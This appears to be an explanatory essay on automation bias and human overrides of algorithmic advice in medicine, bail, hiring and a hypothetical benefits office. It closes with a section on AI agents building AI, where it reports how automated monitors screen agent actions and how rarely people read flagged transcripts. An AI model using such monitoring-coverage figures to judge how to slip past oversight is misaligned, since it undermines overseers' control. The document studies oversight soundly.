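Both experiments used far more wrong advice than a decent system would give, and neither involved real patients, so real clinics could do better or worse. An editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* warns that ordinary time pressure is likely to compound errors from automation bias. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a statistical classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those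 who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if physicians had copied a chatbot that mostly wrote what they would have written anyway. Nobody planted errors in the trial, so it also can't show what physicians would have done with bad advice.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

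Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to Qazi and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that wrong information from any source has the same effect. A misleading textbook or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much, and it would then be odd to blame automation.

To find out whether doctors are biased towards automation in particular, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong advice about the same patients, telling one group that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from a colleague, and give a third group no advice. If the advice did more harm when attributed to the AI system, that would show such a bias.

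In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays often but have less training in it. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

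So the objection looks right, at least for X-rays. The doctors seem to have tended to accept advice in general, and automation bias may be one case of that tendency. The experiment does not show whether a language model's fluent, confident prose persuades people more than the same content from a colleague would. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Gaube and colleagues also had no group without advice, so they could not separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice.

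The radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they followed it just as much. Teaching reviewers to be suspicious of AI may therefore lower their ratings of its advice without making them less likely to follow it.

A colleague's advice also differs in practice from a system's, even if people are equally ready to believe both. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. The benefits office's software gives its answer before the reviewer has looked at the case, and the reviewer can't discuss the answer with it.

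### Making reviewers think first

If reviewers judge less well because they see the AI's recommendation too early, an obvious remedy is to withhold it until they have recorded their own view. This is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice.

The remedy failed in an experiment that Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

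The researchers made the AI less accurate as the experiment went on. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the heartbeat also came from different recordings, a further sign that something had broken.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

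People who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. On the last ten recordings, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. Each group had 24 people, so some of that gap may be chance, but the result doesn't support answering first.

This is because these participants often gave up a right answer they had already reached. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves rather than the AI because the instructions said it had been 96% accurate in testing.

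On that figure, giving way was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings and believes that the AI is right about 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, one of them must be right:

AI right and doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192

Doctor right and AI wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

The AI would be right in six out of seven disagreements. But if its real accuracy has fallen to 50%, only the AI is right in 10% of cases and only the doctor is right in 40%, so the doctor is right in four out of five disagreements. People who form a view first have something to compare with the AI's answer, but they can't tell from the comparison alone which to believe.

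### When seeing the AI first does harm

Other experiments do favour making a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and others after. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

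The researchers also counted people as deferential if every answer they got right was one the AI also got right. Showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential people among the public by an average of 8 percentage points, though this was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest rise among the physicians was 19 points, for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. But the physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is only about four people. The measure is also crude, because each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions, and someone who would have got those cases wrong without help still counts as deferential.

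The order made no difference to overall accuracy. Because the AI was right in most cases, following it more closely prevented about as many errors as it caused.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, clinicians did slightly better, if anything, when they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The trial gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own reasoning with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they gave their analysis before seeing the AI's, and 85% if they saw the AI's first. The difference between the last two scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 9 points better. The AI on its own scored 87%, and nobody had planted errors in its advice.

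These findings conflict less than they seem. Seeing the AI's answer first pulls people towards it, which does little harm if the answer is usually right. People who answer first form a separate opinion, which is useful only if they have good reason to keep it when the AI disagrees, but the participants in the heart-sound experiment had been given a reason to abandon their own answers.

The benefits office's reviewers have a good reason to keep their own judgement when they disagree with a flag. The independent team dismisses 800 flags, of which 760 are wrong, so a reviewer on that team who disagrees with a flag is right 95% of the time. If the office makes reviewers look at the form before they see the label, it should also tell them that only about 30% of flags are right. Otherwise, they may read the form correctly, see "probable overpayment" and change their minds.

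The second opinion can lose its independence as well. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases where the clinician went first, but only 3% where the AI went first. The AI seemed to anchor on the clinician's answer, although its instructions were to analyse the case independently. If the benefits office gave a language model a reviewer's notes and asked for a second opinion, the model's agreement would be weak evidence that the reviewer was right. To get an independent opinion, the office would need to have the model assess the claim without the notes.

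Judging each claim before seeing the AI's label also takes reviewers time. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI help may be most useful when it disrupts people's own thinking least. This extra step is a disruption, and reviewers with a long queue could enter a quick guess just to reveal the label.

### Explanations

Many designers hope that reviewers will catch more of a system's errors if the system explains its predictions. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing some participants only the AI's prediction and confidence, and showing others an explanation as well. One kind of explanation highlighted parts of the photograph, another showed similar images, and a third was text written by the language model GPT-4V.

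The written account had the largest effect on the public, for better and for worse:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

People's accuracy rose by an average of 7.7 points after they saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and by 4.8 points after they saw the prediction alone. The explanation helped more overall because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same size, the explanation would stop being an advantage once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

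The office's reviewers see only flagged claims. About 30% of those flags are correct, even though the model classifies almost 90% of all claims correctly. If reviewers responded as the public did, which is far from certain, a persuasive paragraph under each flag would do more harm than good.

The written explanations rarely invented anything. In one case, the AI wrongly predicted melanoma for an unusual but harmless mole, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign. People without medical training could not tell how little this proved. They also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, but someone with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence.

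The physicians in the study lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, with or without explanations, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Expertise may have protected them, since medical students deferred more on the same task. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The radiologists who read mammograms for Dratsch and colleagues started with much higher accuracy, and even the most experienced of them became much less accurate when the AI was wrong.

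Studies with skin specialists give some support for showing explanations alongside an AI's predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images with no AI, then with its predictions, then with predictions and explanations. The explanations raised their trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists did rise, from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

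An explanation is probably most useful when it directs the reviewer to something they can check. For the cleaner's claim, the explanation "Income in March exceeds the limit" is true, but it makes the flag more convincing. "The payslip dated March covers work in February" would let the reviewer see at once that the flag is wrong.

### Showing the system's doubt

Software can show how likely its answer is to be wrong instead of presenting arguments for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

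Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians a rough idea of what to expect from it. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a traffic light in the matching colour. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families.

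Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the true effect could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. The physicians saw both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely, because physicians can't tell from overall accuracy which three of the six recommendations to distrust.

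The traffic light can only work if the other models detect the error. Here, people had deliberately written the errors into the advice, and three other models may detect these more easily than a mistake ChatGPT makes by itself. Language models learn from similar material and may share some of their mistakes, in which case all three would give a wrong answer a green light. In the benefits office, three models that read the same record without the cleaner's comment would probably all conclude that she owes the money.

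A displayed figure can also be out of date. The 96% in the heart-sound experiment described the AI's performance in testing, and it made people less willing to trust their own judgement after the AI had begun to fail. The benefits office would similarly mislead its reviewers if it showed the cleaner's score of 0.74 as "74% likely". It would do better to show how often flags with similar scores have recently been right.

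An AI can also harm a reviewer's judgement by expressing doubt. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists benefited most from the AI when they were uncertain and it was confident, but its uncertain recommendations made their performance worse. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians should read the rest, seeing its advice only if they are unsure. That would spare clinicians uncertain advice when they are sure of their own reading, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

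### Ignoring good advice

The AI in Rajpurkar's study was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by one common measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. His team attributes this to automation neglect, or giving a system's advice too little weight.

Physicians have done the same with language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the heart-sound experiment, the same people made both errors. They judged 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, while the AI judged 90% correctly, and they then followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

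Reviewers also differ widely in how they respond to advice. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 28% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received and another 28% rejected none of it. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* describes a cardiologist whose low accuracy did not change with AI help, while the other four readers improved as a group. The researchers separated that reader from the rest only after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence of a fixed habit. Still, an average can clearly hide the difference between reviewers who are influenced by advice and those who are not.

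Everett and colleagues think that better design can reduce neglect. They reused the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial, and this time clinicians with AI did clearly better than clinicians without it. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials, so they credit the way their system set the two analyses side by side and commented on the differences. Other explanations are possible because the two trials involved different clinicians.

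Warning reviewers about bad advice can make them neglect good advice. In the benefits office, the independent team dismisses 40 right flags, compared with 12 for the deferential team. If a manager circulated the cleaner's case as a lesson in not trusting the software, reviewers would probably dismiss more flags, both wrong and right. Teaching reviewers to check which month the wages belong to would help them catch the wrong flags without giving them a reason to doubt the rest.

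## Overriding the system: information, time, authority and skill

The independent reviewers in the benefits office dismiss 800 of the 1,350 flags, and 760 of those dismissals are right. This alone does not show that they choose well, because most flags are wrong, and someone who dismissed 800 at random would be right about 563 times. The office could also have the software drop the 800 flags with the lowest scores. If 650 of those flags were wrong, the reviewers would spare 110 more innocent claimants than the software would and let 110 fewer overpayments through. But if the reviewers were right only 600 times, they would do better than chance and the office would still be better off using the software's scores.

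An override improves on the software only when the reviewer has information that the score leaves out, time to look at it, the authority to act on it, and the skill to tell whether it matters.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which software computes from government records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

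The county later discovered a fault that had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones. Most were the same or close, but workers often acted as if they knew when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

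The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent cases with the mandatory label for investigation 66% of the time overall, and 57% of the time when the case should not have had the label. Some of these investigations were probably justified, since a corrected score of 17 is also high.

The recalculation used later records, which weakens the comparison because some details, such as who the suspected abuser was, had changed since the call. If an investigation added facts that raised the recalculated score, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

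They credit the workers' success partly to the other information available to them. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's copy was not. The benefits office's reviewers had no second source until the office added the link to the claimant's form.

### Bail judges and hiring managers

People with extra information don't always use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large American city, who receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain for each defendant. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

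The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, it estimated how many people would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. This avoids counting a judge as inaccurate merely for being lenient. Nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a given score, so the economists could extrapolate from their results to estimate what would have happened if all defendants with that score had been released.

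Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges, and estimated that the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm alone. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. But 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, so banning overrides would also have prevented some good decisions.

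These figures depend on the extrapolation, though other extrapolation methods gave similar results. A release out of compassion also counts as a mistake in these figures if the defendant then misses court. That is defensible here because bail judges in that city must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, but it would not be defensible for most benefits decisions.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The 2017 version counts an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a better colour went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose tenure was 6% to 7% shorter. Tenure matters to these firms because they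 pay for weeks of training and the median worker leaves after 99 days.

The managers might have had good reasons that the data don't show. Some green applicants may have turned down an offer, which would make a second choice look like an exception. Managers might also have preferred people who would work faster, even if they left sooner. But Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. They also found that, among applicants who were passed over and hired later, those with green or yellow scores stayed about 12% to 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants passed over in favour of yellow ones stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

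This evidence shows that managers who made more exceptions had worse hires on average. It does not show that each exception was a mistake. The jobs were also simple, and Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' impressions to be more useful where the work is complex.

### Which overrides help

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. They did not have better files, and both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar years of experience, though the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

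The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail as less important. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after the weaker judges heard a case in which somebody had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, with no such drop among the better judges.

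The hotline workers could correct a faulty copy of a record by looking at the original, whereas most judges who override a bail recommendation are relying on their own prediction of what the defendant will do. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although no experiment has tested it directly. In the benefits office, a reviewer who dismisses the cleaner's flag because her payslip covers February is correcting the record. If the reviewer instead dismisses a flag because the claimant sounded honest on the phone, that is a prediction, and the long history of comparisons between experts and formulas gives little reason to trust it.

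An override can also be right when the prediction is accurate. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would not offend with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with it, perhaps because they lost a job during a few weeks in jail. A judge cannot tell from a high score which defendants bail would stop from offending.

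Likewise, the benefits office may correctly predict that it has overpaid somebody who has no income to repay it from. A reviewer who drops the demand for repayment disagrees with the proposed action, not with the score. If the office's log records both kinds of disagreement as "flag rejected", and the supplier trains the next model on that log, the overpayment will be wrongly treated as a correct benefit claim in the training data.

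### Two randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation for or against cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. So the judge took some notice, but the error rate did not measurably change. An error meant either requiring cash bail from somebody who would have caused no trouble or releasing without it somebody who did.

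An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

Following the Dane County recommendation in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. This need not contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation with its own threshold, whereas Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, it was for cash bail in 36.5%, while the judge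 imposed cash bail in 25%. The scores may therefore have ranked defendants well and still produced bad recommendations because the threshold was too strict.

Imai and colleagues report the opposite imbalance in a second trial, in Utah, where judges were much harsher than the recommendations. When the recommendation was release without cash bail, judges who could not see it still demanded bail (or, occasionally, refused release) about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who could see it. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each area writes its own rule for turning them into recommendations.

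If reviewers nearly always override the system in the same direction, they may be objecting to the threshold. Discussing the threshold openly would be simpler for managers than letting each reviewer correct it one case at a time. Managers in the benefits office should probably have that discussion, since 70% of the flags there were wrong.

### Two minutes and forty seconds per claim

A proper check of a flagged claim might take 30 minutes, including reading the form, comparing it with the payslips and ringing the employer. Checking 1,350 flagged claims this way would take 675 hours. If the office has only 60 hours of reviewers' time, it can spend 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each claim. That is enough time to read the cleaner's comment, but not to reach her employer by phone.

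Dividing the time equally is probably a poor use of it. Reviewers could instead spend one minute on every form, looking only at comments and pay dates. This would take 22.5 hours and leave 37.5, enough for 75 full checks. If the quick look settled 1,000 claims, 275 of the other 350 would still not get a full check. Checking them would take another 137.5 hours.

Bail judges work under similar constraints. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decide from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. They typically ask the defendant nothing, so they have little chance to learn anything that might justify an override. But the best judges worked in the same court, so good overrides are possible despite short hearings when the report already contains the useful facts.

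De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the original records helped the hotline workers, and they cite earlier research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. However, they could not test this by varying how much time the workers had. An office can at least check its logs to see how long reviewers spend and whether they open the form. If a reviewer decides in four seconds without opening the form, that is good evidence that nobody reviewed the claim, although a reviewer who spends half an hour may still get it wrong.

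### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers may know that a flag is wrong and confirm it anyway because disagreeing is harder. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation but not to accept one. The benefits office might similarly let reviewers confirm a flag with one click but require a written reason to dismiss it. If each reason takes ten minutes to write, the independent team's 800 dismissals would take 133 hours, more than twice the time the office has for everything. Reviewers would soon dismiss only the flags that were most clearly wrong.

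Targets can have the same effect. If managers measure reviewers by the money they recover, every correct dismissal counts against the reviewer. Managers may also react more strongly to missed overpayments than to wrongful demands. An audit might trace a missed overpayment to the reviewer, while a wrongful demand comes to light only if the claimant appeals.

Some evidence suggests that people follow recommendations partly to protect themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges' decisions changed even where the risk predictions had not, so new information about the defendant can't fully explain the change. Albright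 suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges, presumably because judges who follow it, unlike those who override it, can point to it if a defendant they release commits a crime.

Public pressure can also change how often people override the system without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. These results may differ because voters mostly hear about released defendants who commit crimes, and rarely about those who were jailed needlessly.

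Offices can make agreeing with the system take about as much effort as disagreeing with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports a proposal by Sokol, who writes on medical ethics, that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, giving a reason other than that the system recommended it. The benefits office could require reviewers to tick which document shows the month in which the claimant earned the wages before they confirm a flag. This would add a few seconds for reviewers who had already checked the file, and no one could do it truthfully without opening the file.

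### What an override rate can show

Critics of automated decisions often treat a low override rate as proof that reviewers rubber-stamp whatever the system proposes. Public bodies differ widely in how often their staff depart from a recommendation that they can see:

| Who decides | Recommendation | Share of decisions that departed from it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in a large American city | Release | 12% | NBER |
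| The same judges | Detain | 54% | NBER |
| Allegheny County call workers | Mandatory investigation | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Judge in Dane County | For or against cash bail | 25% | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
| Judges in Utah | Release without cash bail | 72% | Imai and colleagues |

These rates don't measure whether the people were right. The judges in the first two rows overrode 18% of recommendations overall, and most of these judges made release decisions less accurate by doing so.

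A low override rate is equally hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. If 98% of a system's recommendations are right, perfect reviewers would override 2% of them. In the benefits office, perfect reviewers would dismiss 70% of the flags. The deferential team dismisses 22%, a higher rate than the bail judges', but still sends out 665 wrongful demands.

Checking whether overrides become more common when the system is wrong is more informative than looking at the overall override rate. In Allegheny County, workers rejected 43% of the mandatory labels that resulted from an error, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. The gap is modest, but workers would not produce it by rejecting labels at random or only when tired of paperwork. An extremely low override rate is still a good reason to investigate, particularly if reviewers decide within seconds or claimants win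 most of their appeals.

### Skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode the skills people need when it fails. Her main examples came from industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something unusual went wrong. Taking over required more skill than routine operation, but automation left operators little chance to practise. Bainbridge also noted that the plants of her day depended on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, experience their successors would not have.

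The Allegheny County workers resembled Bainbridge's first generation of operators, because they had learned to screen calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after its introduction will be as good at noticing its errors, but they could not answer this because their data end in 2017.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths on the screen. The study compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4%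 of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The software may not have caused the whole drop. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The season and other changes at the centres could also have contributed. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for some differences between the patients, but they could not adjust for what they had not measured. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only become less watchful, from which they might recover quite quickly. The review found no other direct evidence on the question in the medical literature up to August 2026, so current warnings about deskilling rely mostly on a single before-and-after study.

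Any loss must also be weighed against the software's benefits. In one randomised trial, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 9 percentage points in examinations with the software and fell by 6 in those without it, its overall rate would rise as long as it used the software in more than 40% of examinations. This is only a rough guide because the trials involved different patients. It also leaves out patients whose growths the software misses, who depend on the doctor to spot them.

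Regular practice without the system should help people keep their skills but may not be enough to build them. The better and worse bail judges had a similar number of years of experience, perhaps because a judge seldom gets clear evidence that a particular decision was wrong. For example, a judge who jails a defendant cannot find out whether he would have come to court. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people who learn the right answer after each case become better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's.

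Reviewers in the benefits office rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The office could phone the employers involved in a random sample of both confirmed and dismissed flags, then tell each reviewer what it found. Forty 30-minute calls would take 20 hours, a third of the time the office has set aside for reviewing flags.

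## Long chains of AI agents with few human checks

A reviewer who checks a flag has one recommendation to accept or reject. The reviewer's job changes if the benefits office gives the whole claim to an AI agent. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a database or an email account, reads the result and chooses the next action. Suppose the agent takes 50 steps to read the cleaner's form, fetch her payroll data, work out which wages belong to which month, calculate the debt, write the letter and schedule the deduction. A person sees only a few of those steps.

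### How small errors add up

If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So about four claims in ten contain at least one error. Now add a checker that examines every step, catches 90% of the errors and gets them corrected. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a claim with no errors becomes:

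0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

In practice, later steps depend on earlier ones. A survey by Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, describes how an agent's context, its working record of the task, grows as each step adds its output for later steps to use. If the agent enters February's wages as March income at step 6, it can carry out every later step correctly and still wrongly demand money from the cleaner.

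Errors therefore tend to cluster in the same claims. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more than 60% of claims free of errors, but the faulty claims contain several errors that are consistent with each other, which makes those claims look right. Agents can also correct some of their own mistakes, as when a coding agent runs a test that fails. The 60% figure illustrates how quickly small errors can add up, but a real agent might do much better or worse.

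A single check at the end would work about as well as checking every step if it caught 90% of the faulty claims, since 96% of all claims would then be right. But a wrong figure is harder to find after 50 steps than at the step where it arose, and by then the agent may have sent the letter.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The 95% figure assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose instead that half the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, such as assuming that somebody earned a payment in the month they received it. The checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest, or 45% overall.

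| Checking at each step | Errors left per step | Claims with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 60.5% |
| One independent checker | 0.1% | 95.1% |
| One checker that shares half of the blind spots | 0.55% | 75.9% |
| Three checkers that all share the same half | About 0.5% | 77.8% |
| Three independent checkers | 0.001% | 99.95% |

Adding more checkers hardly helps if they all misunderstand the same thing. The cheapest way to check an AI agent's work is usually with another AI model, which may make the same mistakes. An office can reduce these shared mistakes by using a different kind of check, such as comparing the work with a fixed rule or a document that the agent did not write.

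### AI agents in AI development

AI companies use long chains of agents to build their next models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the work that companies are passing to agents into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing research code and preparing training data. Review means monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking their work. Decision-making means setting the direction of research and authorising major steps, such as releasing a model. The report uses "Handoff" to mean the whole transfer of these functions to AI, up to the point where no person takes part, rather than the transfer of a single case.

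Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

Execution is the part of the work that has been handed over to AI the most. Anthropic reports that its Claude models write more than 90% of the code it merges, and that in August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The figure therefore measures how much of the work Claude does under supervision, not who authorises a release. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the rise that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, which the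 figure doesn't show.

Most of the figures on review come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another automated system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to people. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as described by the blog ai.rud.is (2026), gives the same figure of 50 and adds that AI control researchers read these transcripts after a second automated stage has filtered out false positives.

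People read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one or two million. They also estimate that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of OpenAI's agents' internal coding sessions reach a person.

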